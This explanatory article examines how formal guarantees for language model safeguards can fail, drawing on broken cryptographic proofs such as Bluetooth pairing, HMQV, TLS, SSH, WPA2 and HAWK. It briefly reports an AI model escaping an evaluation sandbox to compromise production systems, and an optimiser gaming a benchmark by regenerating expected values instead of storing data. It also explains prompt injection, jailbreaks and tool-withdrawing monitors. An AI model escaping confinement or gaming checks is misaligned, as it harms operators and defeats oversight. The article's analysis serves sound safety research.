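# When formal safety guarantees for language model safeguards mislead

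## What does a formal guarantee for a language model safeguard say?

A formal guarantee is a mathematical statement that a system has a stated property whenever stated premises hold. Researchers and developers give such guarantees for the filters, monitors and permission systems around language models, in the form of proofs, certificates or statistical bounds. People want them because a theorem covers every case in a class, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, while testing covers only the cases that somebody tried. But a theorem is about a mathematical description of the safeguard, so a system with a correct proof can still be unsafe if the real attacker, the real software or the real meaning of harm differs from that description.

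### Language models, safeguards and attacks

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, such as answers, translations or computer code. Many models now also work as agents, which means they can use tools to search the web, run programs or send emails.

A safeguard is any measure inside or outside the model meant to prevent harmful outputs or actions. Developers train models to refuse some requests and add guardrails, which are safeguards outside the model that check its inputs, outputs or actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a typical mix of alignment training, sandboxes that confine a model during research, safeguards that block, and monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this layering defence-in-depth, which it defines as using several independent safeguards so that others remain in place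 if one fails.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent, and the attacker is the user. In a prompt injection, the user is more often the victim. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and the model reads them and follows them as if they came from the user. Models are vulnerable to this because they receive instructions and the text they are asked to read through the same channel. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) recommends that organisations assume prompt injection will happen and limit the damage it can do. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their goal.

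### The general form

Most of the guarantees that researchers offer for these safeguards fit one template:

> For every attacker in class T, if premises H hold, the system model M produces the bad event B (defined by specification S) with probability at most e.

Suppose an assistant can read a person's email and write replies. Its safeguard is an address rule, enforced by a small program that, before a message goes out, checks that the recipient is in the user's address book.

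- **T** is the threat model, the description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Here it might contain every outsider who wants the user's files, knows how the rule works and can send the user email, but cannot edit the address book. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers along much the same lines, by goals, capabilities and knowledge.
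- **M** is the system model, a mathematical stand-in for the assistant. It receives mail, writes text and has one send function, through which every outgoing message passes.
- **S** is the specification, the formal definition of the behaviour that counts as safe or unsafe. A message is unsafe if its recipient is not in the address book.
- **B** is the event that the assistant sends an unsafe message.
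- **H** is the set of premises, the conditions that must be true for the theorem to apply to the deployed system. One is that the check runs before every message. Another is that only the user adds addresses.
- **e** is the bound. If the program compares addresses letter by letter, e can be zero. If a small trained classifier decides whether a recipient counts as a known contact, the developer may be able to prove only that it errs in at most 1% of attempts.

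Formal verification covers the case where e is zero. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says it provides a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", but adds that the methods of 2025 could not give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still argues for verifying the parts of a system that people can define formally, because a proof removes an entire class of vulnerabilities, while a patch removes one instance. Other guarantees are narrower, such as a certificate, which is computed for a particular input or set of inputs. Many statistical bounds assume exchangeability, which means that test cases and future cases could be shuffled together without changing their joint distribution.

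A theorem in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) applies the template to agents. A monitor detects when the agent first reads untrusted text and from then on withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. The injections are then harmless whatever the agent was planning to do, as long as each can make only a single call. The theorem also assumes that nobody ever restores the withdrawn tools. An agent that serves one request after another needs them back, so the paper proves a second theorem, in which the tools return only when a fresh model session begins. This theorem requires a new premise, that the model cannot go on obeying forever.

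### Where proof and deployment separate

Cryptographers have worked with theorems of this form for decades, and attackers have broken a number of the schemes that the theorems covered. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, divide a security proof into a description of the scheme, definitions of the adversary and its goal, explicit assumptions, and the proof itself. The proof is often a security reduction, which shows that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a problem believed to be hard. They add that, ideally, somebody then explains to practitioners exactly what the theorem establishes. Each part can fail to match the deployed system, and the mail assistant provides an example of each mismatch.

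| Part of the proof | How the deployment differs | In the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Other software | The assistant can also send calendar invitations, which skip the check |
| Definitions | Another attacker | The attacker controls the account of a colleague who is in the address book |
| Definitions | Another meaning of harm | The assistant asks the payroll office, a known contact, to change the user's bank details |
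| Assumptions | A premise that is false, or that nobody can check | The user's phone adds new addresses by itself; no one can tell whether every contact is honest |
| Proof | A bound too loose to matter | The bound is 1% per attempt, and the attacker sends a thousand emails |
| Interpretation | A careless reading | The sales page promises that the assistant "provably cannot leak data" |

Engineers are most familiar with differences in software. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call the distance between the assumed environment and the real one the model gap. In one of their cases, from July 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation exploited an unknown flaw in its sandbox, reached the internet and compromised production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The evaluators had assumed the sandbox was isolated. The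 case involved no theorem, but any theorem that assumed isolation would have stopped applying when the model reached the internet.

Attackers are harder to define correctly than the things studied elsewhere in applied mathematics, because they are people trying to defeat the definition. Koblitz and Menezes point to a history of formal models that left out much of what real attackers could do.

Harm raises a different problem because it may have no formal definition. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) observe that "harmful behavior" has no natural specification over strings of text, so they use a collection of known harmful examples instead. Even ordinary software requirements leave out what everyone takes for granted. Krentsel and colleagues describe an automated optimiser tasked with speeding up a data store. It achieved about six times the throughput and passed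 every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on demand. It never stored the data, and no one had written down that it had to.

Some premises assume much more than others. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) contains a machine-checked result about when a system may release an answer as supported by its sources. The result assumes that other language components have correctly split the answer into claims and correctly judged whether the sources support them. Most of the difficulty is in those two steps. Some proofs also rely on an idealised model, a simplified stand-in for a real component that allows the proof to be completed. Koblitz and Menezes report the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein's suggestion that using such a model be read as stipulating that the attack will not exploit any feature of that component. Certificates against jailbreaks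 are conditional in the same way. If an attack falls outside the premise, the defence "inherits whatever the raw model does", as Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy write in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026).

A bound can be correct and still too weak to be useful. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1% and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries a hundred times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Koblitz and Menezes note that the risk also grows with the number of targets. If an attack has a chance ε of succeeding against one user, its chance of succeeding against at least one of n users is roughly nε, so a risk that is acceptable to each user may be unacceptable to whoever runs the system.

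People often misread these guarantees, partly because the vocabulary is misleading. In image classification, a robustness certificate establishes that no change to an image below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that it does not establish that the answer was right, or that nobody had already tampered with the image. Their example is a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, which makes it certifiable everywhere but useless. They warn that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security, especially if a deployer trusts the guarantee and leaves out other protections.

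### What the bound becomes when the premise sometimes fails

Suppose that the theorem is correct, and let H now stand for everything that must be true of an attack for the theorem to cover it, including the right attacker and the right software. The theorem gives Pr[B | H] ≤ e. It gives nothing for the remaining attacks, so the only safe figure for those is 1. By the law of total probability,

Pr[B] = Pr[B | H] · Pr[H] + Pr[B | not H] · Pr[not H] ≤ e · Pr[H] + Pr[not H].

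Let the mail assistant have a proved bound of 1%, and let 60% of attacks go through the send function while the other 40% use calendar invitations. Then

Pr[B] ≤ 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.40 = 0.406.

A theorem with a 1% bound guarantees only that the overall failure rate is at most 40.6%. The actual rate may be lower, since the model may refuse most of the uncovered attacks on its own, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that. Nearly all of the 40.6% comes from the second term, which counts the uncovered attacks. If the developer tightened the theorem's bound a hundredfold, to 0.01%, the overall bound would still be just over 40.0%. It would drop to 10.9% if the developer instead kept the 1% bound and routed some invitations through the check, so that the premise held for 90% of attacks.

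The 60% describes attacks from some past period, and attackers can change their methods. Once they learn that invitations skip the check, they may switch to invitations, and the share of attacks that the theorem covers may fall towards zero while the ceiling rises towards 100%.

The same identity applies when the doubt is about whether an argument is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies it to estimates of catastrophic risk. If a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the reader's own estimate should be just over one in a million. Even a proof of impossibility establishes only that the probability is zero if the argument is sound. Doubts also accumulate over several premises.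 *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, and finds that a reader who is 95% confident in one supporting claim must be certain of all the others to be 95% confident in the conclusion.

### False guarantees and misleading ones

A guarantee is false if an error in its proof means that the conclusion does not follow from the premises. Other mathematicians, or software that checks proofs line by line, can find such errors. A guarantee can also mislead when its theorem is true, if people rely on it for a system or an attack that it does not cover. Checking the proof again will not reveal this, because the mismatch is between the theorem and the real system or attack.

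Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that match for open and changing systems, because any fuller description of the world is another model that may omit something. They allow exceptions for bounded cases. An 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two small numbers, has finitely many inputs and one agreed right answer for each, so a proof about its arithmetic leaves nothing out, although timing and overheating need separate treatment. A language model's safeguard is far less bounded than an adder, but some of its parts, such as the letter-by-letter comparison of addresses, are fairly similar to one.

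It also matters whether a premise is known to be false or cannot be checked. A developer who finds that 40% of attacks use invitations knows that the premise is false, what number to put into the formula and what to repair. If the premise cannot be checked, the developer has no such number, and the ceiling could be anywhere between e and 1. Koblitz and Menezes describe a cryptographic protocol that is secure only if the other party has chosen its parameters properly, and there is no known efficient way to verify this. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* has a similar condition, that a model cannot obey for ever, which a finite log of an agent's behaviour can neither confirm nor refute.

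### Proofs and red-teaming

The usual alternative to a proof is red-teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a system misbehave. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI reported, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), how much it cost to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. The fuller report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims only that some systems resist "the jailbreak families we tested". Red-teaming establishes "only the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks ...", as Kezins and colleagues put it.

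Measurement still has the advantage of testing the real system. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard Anthropic uses, in which the model assesses each conversation for misuse after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Nobody has proved anything about this safeguard, but the figures come from the deployed model and its actual software. They are measured against another classifier, though, so they leave out any misuse that both miss.

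A measured rate can look like a proved bound. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Those figures are averages over one collection of attacks, and a new attack could succeed much more often. A proved e of 1% would hold for every attacker in T, including the strongest and any future ones, but it applies to a real attacker only if that attacker is in T and the premises are true of the system under attack.

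## How were cryptographic schemes broken after being proved secure?

Cryptographers usually support a scheme with a security reduction, which shows that breaking the scheme would require solving a mathematical problem that people have long failed to solve. They rarely prove outright that nobody can break it. Several schemes with such proofs were later broken because the product or the attacker differed from the one in the proof.

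### How a security reduction works

A simplified version of a scheme Michael Rabin published in 1979 illustrates the method. The owner picks two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product N. To encrypt a message m, anyone can compute c = m² mod N, the remainder when m² is divided by N. The owner uses p and q to find the square roots of c and so recover m. The hard problem is factoring N, which means finding p and q from N alone.

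1. Suppose somebody has a program that finds a square root of any such c without knowing p and q.
2. Pick a random number r, compute c = r² mod N, and give c to the program.
3. The program returns a number s with the same square as r. In general c has four square roots, which are r, −r and two others, and nothing in c indicates which of them was the starting point.
4. With probability one half, s is therefore one of the two others. In that case the greatest common divisor of s − r and N is p or q.

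With N = 77 and r = 10, for example, c is 23. If the program returns s = 45, whose square also leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77, then s − r is 35, and the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7, a factor of N. Anyone who could decrypt could factor N after about two tries on average, so if factoring is hard, decryption is hard too.

This argument applies to an attacker who sees only N and encrypted messages. A real attacker may also be able to send numbers to the owner's server and see the square roots that come back. That attacker can use the server in place of the program in step 1 and follow the remaining steps to factor N. The theorem is still true, but its proof gives an attacker with this access a method for breaking the scheme.

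This is why modern definitions of security usually let the hypothetical attacker request decryptions. A reduction can also fail because the problem assumed to be hard turns out to be easy or because the proof has an error, but neither was the main cause in most of the cases that follow.

### Bluetooth pairing

Two Bluetooth devices, such as a phone and a car, agree on a secret key when their owner first pairs them. They use points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs of numbers (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + cx + d in arithmetic modulo a large prime. Points can be added together, so a device can multiply a point by a whole number by adding it to itself repeatedly. The phone picks a secret number a and sends A = aP, where P is a fixed public point. The car picks a secret number b and sends B = bP. The phone then computes aB and the car computes bA. Both results equal abP, and the devices use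 its x-coordinate as their key. An eavesdropper sees A and B, but nobody knows an efficient way to compute abP from them.

An intruder who can alter messages in transit is more dangerous, since he could replace A and B with his own keys. In Numeric Comparison mode, each device therefore computes a six-digit number from the two public keys and some fresh random values, and the owner confirms that the two displays match. If someone has swapped a key, the numbers should differ. The designers' stated goal was to limit an intruder's chance of success to one in a million.

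In 2009 Lindell proved in *Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode* that Bluetooth 2.1's numeric comparison mode is secure under suitable assumptions about its cryptographic functions. The proof did not use the common shortcut of treating any of those functions as ideal random functions.

Nine years later, Biham and Neumann's *Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing* described an attack in which the intruder keeps the x-coordinate of each public key but changes the y-coordinate. The displays still match because real devices compute the six digits from the x-coordinates only. The altered point is no longer on the right curve, but the formulas for adding points never use the constant d, so a device that does not check the point continues the arithmetic on a different curve.

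The intruder chooses the altered point so that it has only two multiples, itself and a neutral element that behaves like zero. Multiplying the point by an even number gives the neutral element. If both devices picked even secrets, they end up with the same key, which the intruder knows. Each secret is even with probability one half, so the attack succeeds 25% of the time, and otherwise the pairing fails. A version in which the intruder also interferes with a later stage succeeds 50% of the time.

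Koblitz and Menezes trace the failure to a simplification in the proof. Lindell treated the public keys as elements of an abstract group, which has a rule for adding elements but no x-coordinates, so the devices in the proof compute their six digits from the whole of A and B.

| Step | In the proof | In the product |
|---|---|---|
| A device receives a public key | The key is a group element by definition | The key is two numbers, which may not be on the curve |
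| It computes the six digits | From both keys in full | From the two x-coordinates |
| An intruder has changed only the y-coordinates | The displays differ with probability 0.999999 | The displays match |

The last row is where the guarantee stops applying. In the protocol that Lindell analysed, the owner would almost certainly notice the attack.

People had known for years that unchecked points were dangerous. *Validation of Elliptic Curve Public Keys* (Antipa, Brown and colleagues, 2003) had described practical attacks on other standardised protocols, and Biham and Neumann cite a 2008 patent that explained how a related attack could break Bluetooth pairing. The Bluetooth specification listed checking the curve equation as one of three optional precautions. Most manufacturers chose another of these, changing the device's private key regularly. That protects the private key from gradual exposure,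 but doesn't stop an attack that recovers the shared key of a single pairing.

According to its notice *Validation of Elliptic Curve Parameters*, Bluetooth SIG, the industry body that maintains the standard, fixed the flaw by requiring products to validate every public key they receive in such procedures. Its qualification programme now tests for the flaw. It knew of no malicious use, and the attack worked only if both devices were vulnerable and the intruder was within wireless range during pairing. CERT Coordination Center's *Bluetooth implementations may not sufficiently validate elliptic curve parameters* (2018) records patches for Android in June 2018 and for Apple's systems in July.

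Fischlin and Sanina point out in *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite* that Lindell's proof also assumed a fresh key pair for every pairing and used the public keys to identify which two sessions belong together. The standard lets a device reuse its key pair, so strictly speaking the theorem does not even guarantee that the real protocol works correctly between honest devices. The proof covers Numeric Comparison only in isolation, while a product offers several modes. In one published attack, the intruder runs Numeric Comparison with one device and a passkey mode with the other. The user sees six digits in both cases and approves both connections.

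Fischlin and Sanina conclude that the whole suite is not secure in the usual sense, so nobody can prove that it is. They prove a weaker result, that later connections are safe if no one interfered with the first.

A second missing check was discovered later. A device could be vulnerable in passkey mode if it accepted a public key with the same x-coordinate as its own. In version 5.4 of the specification, the Bluetooth SIG recommended rejecting such keys, but it did not require this until version 6.0.

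### Checks that the proof did not seem to need

The choice of mathematics in the Bluetooth proof introduced the assumption that keys are well formed. Ordinary wording can also introduce such an assumption. If a protocol description reads "Bob sends Alice a group element", a proof may assume that whatever Alice receives is a group element, although an attacker in Bob's place can send anything.

Koblitz and Menezes list several protocols with this defect. One is an internationally standardised scheme that lets a security chip prove it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. The standard omitted a check that the chip's credentials were not made up of neutral elements, so anybody could produce valid signatures on a chip's behalf. Another is a method for verifying many digital signatures at once. Its designers wrote that it could be proved sound, but omitted the details for lack of space.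 The method did not check that one component of each signature belonged to the right group, and two researchers used the omission to break it. The check would have taken a lot of computation, which conflicts with the method's purpose of saving time.

The designer of HMQV deliberately left out a check, relying on a security proof. HMQV is a variant of MQV, a widely standardised key-agreement protocol that the US National Security Agency had chosen for protecting government information. Both protocols work in a group G of prime order that usually sits inside a larger group. Under several of the MQV standards, each party had to check that the value it received was in G, which in some settings requires an extra exponentiation, the slowest operation in the protocol. Krawczyk (2005), in *HMQV*, argued that MQV could not be proved secure and presented a replacement with proofs. One advantage of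 the replacement was speed, since it "provably dispenses" with the check and only needs the received value not to be zero.

The HMQV paper appeared online in mid-June 2005. By the end of the month, Menezes had published *Another Look at HMQV*, which describes attacks that recover a victim's long-term private key. If the attacker sends a value from a very small subgroup outside G, the victim's response depends only on the remainder when the private key is divided by some small number. The attacker can find that remainder by trying all the possibilities, and can determine the whole key by collecting enough remainders for different small numbers.

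The attack is most realistic against the version of HMQV in which only one party sends a message. Against the two-message version, the attacker must also learn some of the victim's temporary secrets, but Krawczyk had claimed to prove that HMQV withstood that kind of leak.

In July, Krawczyk added a preface conceding that one proof "implicitly assumes" that a received value lies in G. He also conceded that this must be checked in the one-message version and wherever temporary secrets might leak. He rejected Menezes's claim that the proof of the core protocol was also flawed, and maintained that implementers who protect their temporary secrets can skip the check.

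Menezes disagreed, because an attacker may need only a few bits of each temporary secret and can sometimes get them by measuring a device's power consumption. The check also adds almost no computation on elliptic curves if the implementer builds it into the key computation, so Menezes seems to be right about the check, at least in that setting. The dispute about the core proof matters less in practice, because Krawczyk's concession already means that the original claim was too broad.

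Menezes's repaired version, HMQV-1, restores the check and loses the speed advantage. The one-message version also had to include the parties' identities in the key computation to prevent a different attack. Menezes and Ustaoğlu (2006), in *On the importance of public-key validation in the MQV and HMQV*, then found further attacks on both protocols when parties do not validate public keys properly.

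The designers of MQV included the validation step because of a known attack. Krawczyk removed it because the proof did not need it, but a proof can show that a precaution is unnecessary only against the attackers it describes. For this reason, Koblitz and Menezes recommend keeping some validation steps as a safety margin. The same reasoning applies when a developer removes a guardrail around a language model because a theorem holds without it.

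### Error messages and timing

A program that handles secrets also gives off information beyond its official output, such as how long it runs, how much power it uses, and which errors it returns. Attacks that use this information are called side-channel attacks. In 2001, James Manger showed how to decrypt messages in one version of the RSA encryption scheme by observing how, or how quickly, a device rejected malformed messages. The mail assistant from the previous section would have a side channel if a sender could tell whether a message was blocked by the address rule or failed for another reason, because the difference would reveal who is in the address book.

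The history of TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, shows how hard it is to include such details in a proof. Older versions encrypted data in fixed-size blocks with a method called CBC, in which each block of ciphertext affects the encryption of the next. Before encrypting, the sender attached an authentication tag, which lets the receiver detect tampering, and then added padding to fill the last block. As Koblitz and Menezes recount, Krawczyk proved in 2001 that this order of operations was secure with CBC, and told users that current implementations were safe. The proof simplified the protocol by leaving out the padding and by giving each packet a new random starting value, whereas the real protocol reused the last block of the previous packet.

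In 2003 researchers recovered plaintext by sending altered messages and inferring, perhaps from the response time, whether the receiver had rejected each one because of its padding or its tag. In 2011 an attack called BEAST exploited the reused starting value.

Version 1.1 of TLS, from 2006, was meant to close the padding channel by making the receiver check the tag even when the padding was wrong. This left a small difference in processing time that people thought nobody could exploit. In 2011 Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved the revised scheme secure with the padding included, but warned that the result might not apply if an attacker could tell one kind of failure from another. Two years later AlFardan and Paterson measured the remaining time difference precisely enough to recover plaintext. They correctly wrote that their attack did not contradict the proof, since the 2011 warning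 covered this case. TLS 1.3, released in 2018, removed CBC.

One response, called leakage resilience, is to include the leak in the definition of the attacker. Cryptographers prove that a scheme stays secure as long as an attacker learns no more than, say, half the bits of the private key. Koblitz and Menezes object that no one can guarantee such a limit for a real device, because the amount that leaks depends on the hardware and on how close the attacker gets. The schemes are also more complicated, which gives attackers more parts to attack. Even simple countermeasures can backfire. For example, dummy operations that hide a timing difference may help an attacker who can induce faults, since a fault during a dummy operation does not change the result.

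Where the channel is narrower and the software determines it, cryptographers have had more success, as in the case of SSH.

### SSH encryption

Administrators use SSH to log in to other computers over the internet. In *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002) found that SSH's encryption was insecure. They proposed modified versions that required little change to existing software, and proved that these protected the privacy and integrity of messages. Some used CBC and others used counter mode, which encrypts by combining the message with a stream of pseudorandom bits. In a draft for SSH implementers, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2005) described new encryption methods and wrote that the cryptographic part of an application that adopted them would "provably resist" several classes of attack, including attacks based on the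 receiver's reactions.

In *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (2009), Albrecht, Paterson and Watson recovered plaintext from OpenSSH, a widely used SSH implementation, in its default configuration with CBC. They could obtain 32 bits of a chosen block with probability 2⁻¹⁸, or about one in 262,000, whereas guessing 32 random bits would succeed about once in 4.3 billion tries. They could also obtain 14 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁴, which is no better than guessing 14 random bits, except that the attacker can verify the result and a guesser cannot. The CERT Coordination Center noted that each attempt ends the connection, which limits the attack in practice.

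The attack exploits the packet length, which SSH encrypts in the first field of each packet. The receiver must decrypt the length and act on it before receiving the authentication tag at the end of the packet. If an attacker gets the receiver to treat a captured block as the start of a new packet, the amount of data the receiver accepts before reporting an error reveals part of the block's plaintext. The 2002 analysis did not cover this leak because it assumed that each ciphertext arrived whole and that the receiver then returned either a message or an error.

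The software that Albrecht and colleagues attacked used the older form of CBC by default, which the 2002 paper had not proved secure. Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, still write that the attacks "partially invalidate" the earlier analysis. They built a new model in which data arrives piece by piece and the receiver's behaviour depends on the decrypted length, and proved that SSH with counter mode is secure in it. The advice to use counter mode was therefore good, although the original theorem was not enough to justify it.

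Counter mode was the main fix, but it reached users slowly. The OpenSSH developers complained in their first response that the public report lacked the technical detail they needed to assess the attack. Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues scanned the internet in late 2015 and found 130,980 OpenSSH servers still vulnerable to the attack (*A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*).

### Attackers with a different goal

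A definition of security also specifies what the attacker is trying to achieve, and a real attacker may have a different goal. WPA2, a standard for protecting Wi-Fi networks, starts each connection with a four-message handshake in which a device and an access point agree on a key. In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005) proved that the key stays secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* how to decrypt WPA2 traffic without violating either property.

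After the handshake, the device encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits computed from the key and a packet counter. The counter must never repeat a value under the same key, because the stream would then repeat too. If two messages m₁ and m₂ share a stream k, their ciphertexts are m₁ ⊕ k and m₂ ⊕ k, where ⊕ adds the bits without carrying. Adding the ciphertexts in the same way cancels k and leaves m₁ ⊕ m₂, so anyone who knows one message can work out the other.

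The access point may resend the third message of the handshake if it gets no answer. Many devices reinstalled the same key and reset the counter when they received the message again, and an attacker could trigger this. The attacker never learned the key, which is all the secrecy theorem guaranteed. The 2005 analysis described how the two sides agree on a key but not when a device should install it, so reinstallation was outside the model. Manufacturers fixed the flaw by changing their software so that a device does not reinstall a key already in use.

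Digital signatures have a similar gap that took decades to become important. The standard definition, from 1984, requires that nobody can forge another person's signature on a new message. It does not rule out an attacker taking Alice's existing signature and constructing a new key pair under which it appears to be the attacker's own. Nobody had a reason to do that with handwritten signatures, but in an online lottery where players sign their chosen numbers, it would let someone else claim Alice's prize. Koblitz and Menezes note that some schemes that meet the 1984 definition permit this.

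In 2015 a researcher found this weakness in a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. It would have let an attacker obtain a valid certificate for any site, but the developers corrected the protocol before releasing it. The standard form of the attack fails if signers include their public key in the message and recipients check for it. Neither the 1984 definition nor the commonly used signature standards require this.

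## How much is a security proof worth if its assumptions may be false?

Attackers broke Bluetooth, SSH and WPA2 without solving the hard mathematical problems underlying them. But the hardness of such problems is also an assumption, and AI models overturned some assumptions of this kind in 2026.

### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signature schemes now in use. Its signatures are short, and it runs quickly even on cheap hardware. According to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a set of slides, many people saw it as a successor to Falcon, a scheme NIST had already selected for standardisation. In May 2026, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round* (2026) listed HAWK among the nine schemes still under consideration.

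HAWK uses a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. The secret key is a matrix B made of short vectors that generate the grid. The public key is Q = B\*B, where B\* is the conjugate transpose of B. Q fixes the lengths and angles in the grid without directly revealing the short vectors. The specification, by Bos, Bronchain and colleagues (2025), in *HAWK*, connects the scheme's security with two problems:

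- **The one more shortest vector problem.** The attacker receives Q and a supply of random short vectors from the grid, and must find another short vector that does not follow trivially from those. Bos and colleagues proved that anyone who can forge HAWK signatures can solve this problem.
- **The module lattice isomorphism problem.** The attacker must find B, or an equivalent key, from Q alone. This is simply the task of recovering the key, and the evidence that it was hard was that nobody knew a fast method.

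The theorem about forgery provided less assurance than it might seem to, because it assumed that the one-more shortest vector problem is hard. Bos and colleagues acknowledge that this problem "can be efficiently solved" with the key sizes HAWK uses. They could have avoided this with larger keys but chose not to. The theorem therefore set no useful minimum on the computation needed to forge a signature. This did not break HAWK, because the reduction only turns a method for forging signatures into a method for solving the problem, and nobody knows how to do the reverse.

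The designers were open about this. They used the reduction as evidence for the general design and chose the key sizes based on experiments with the best known attacks. *Hawk*, the original paper, had already noted that the scheme "makes more aggressive choices" than its reduction allows.

Bos and colleagues also had to change the problem itself. Other researchers had found that anyone could win the original game trivially by using a symmetry of the grid to turn one of the supplied vectors into a new one of the same length. Bos and colleagues excluded such vectors and proved the theorem again. Koblitz and Menezes had argued years earlier that people have little reason to study a problem that matters only because it appears in one proof, since the designers can answer a solution with a new proof that assumes something slightly different.

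The July 2026 attack was on key recovery. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found it in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from one researcher who was not an expert in lattices. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis show how to compute from Q a smaller lattice in which one of the shortest vectors encodes a hidden symmetry of HAWK's grid. Methods already published by other researchers then recover a working key from that symmetry. For HAWK-512, the attacker must search for shortest vectors in 257 dimensions, whereas the best earlier attack needed blocks of about 452. The central result is itself a reduction, and its proof needs no unproved assumption.

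The estimated number of elementary operations needed to recover a HAWK-512 key fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, a factor of about four trillion. For HAWK-1024 it fell from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². In a few hours on one server, Straznickas and Weis also recovered a key for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a target.

Even 2¹⁰⁸ operations would take about ten million years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ per second, so the attack would not have exposed anyone's HAWK-512 key immediately. But the scheme was weaker than its designers had claimed. Restoring the claimed strength would require keys twice as large, which would remove much of the reason for choosing HAWK. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. The attack does not apply to Falcon.

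A separate claim in the specification, that unmodified HAWK has certain protections beyond unforgeability, also failed. Dao (2026) refuted it by constructing degenerate public keys for which an all-zero signature is valid on almost any message. HAWK's signature verifier hardly checks the public key, much like the Bluetooth devices that accepted points off the curve.

### When an assumption is only slightly false

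The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. After decades in which nobody lowered either exponent, researchers hypothesized that nobody could. They used reductions to argue that many other problems must be slow to solve too.

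*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with an algorithm that Claude discovered. The running-time exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Claude also verified the main results with Lean, a program that checks proofs.

The practical effect is tiny. For 3SUM, the new algorithm reduces the number of steps by a factor of

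n² / n^1.9992 = n^0.0008.

With a billion numbers this is about 1.017, a saving of less than 2%. To halve the work, n would have to be 2¹²⁵⁰, or about 10³⁷⁶. Even these figures overstate the saving, because they leave out constant factors that Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous". Researchers have used problems of this kind to outline proof-of-work schemes, in which a computer must show that it has done a certain amount of calculation. Someone who used this algorithm to cheat would gain nothing at any realistic input size.

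The effect on theorems is much larger. A proof that some problem takes about n² steps if the 3SUM hypothesis holds is still correct, but its premise is false, so it no longer gives any reason to think the problem is slow to solve, though it may still be. For example, people used to cite the 3SUM hypothesis to explain why nobody could find a much faster way to check whether three of n points in a plane lie on a line. Whether a faster way exists is now an open question.

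One could replace the old hypothesis with a weaker one, for example that 3SUM takes at least n^1.99 steps, and many of the reductions would then give slightly weaker conclusions. But there is no reason to believe in the exponent 1.99 comparable to the reason for believing in 2, which was that the obvious method takes about n^2 steps and decades of work had not lowered the exponent. Researchers found several improvements within days of the announcement. By mid-November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, had a 3SUM algorithm that takes about five pages to explain. They also refuted the corresponding hypothesis for sums of any larger odd number of terms.

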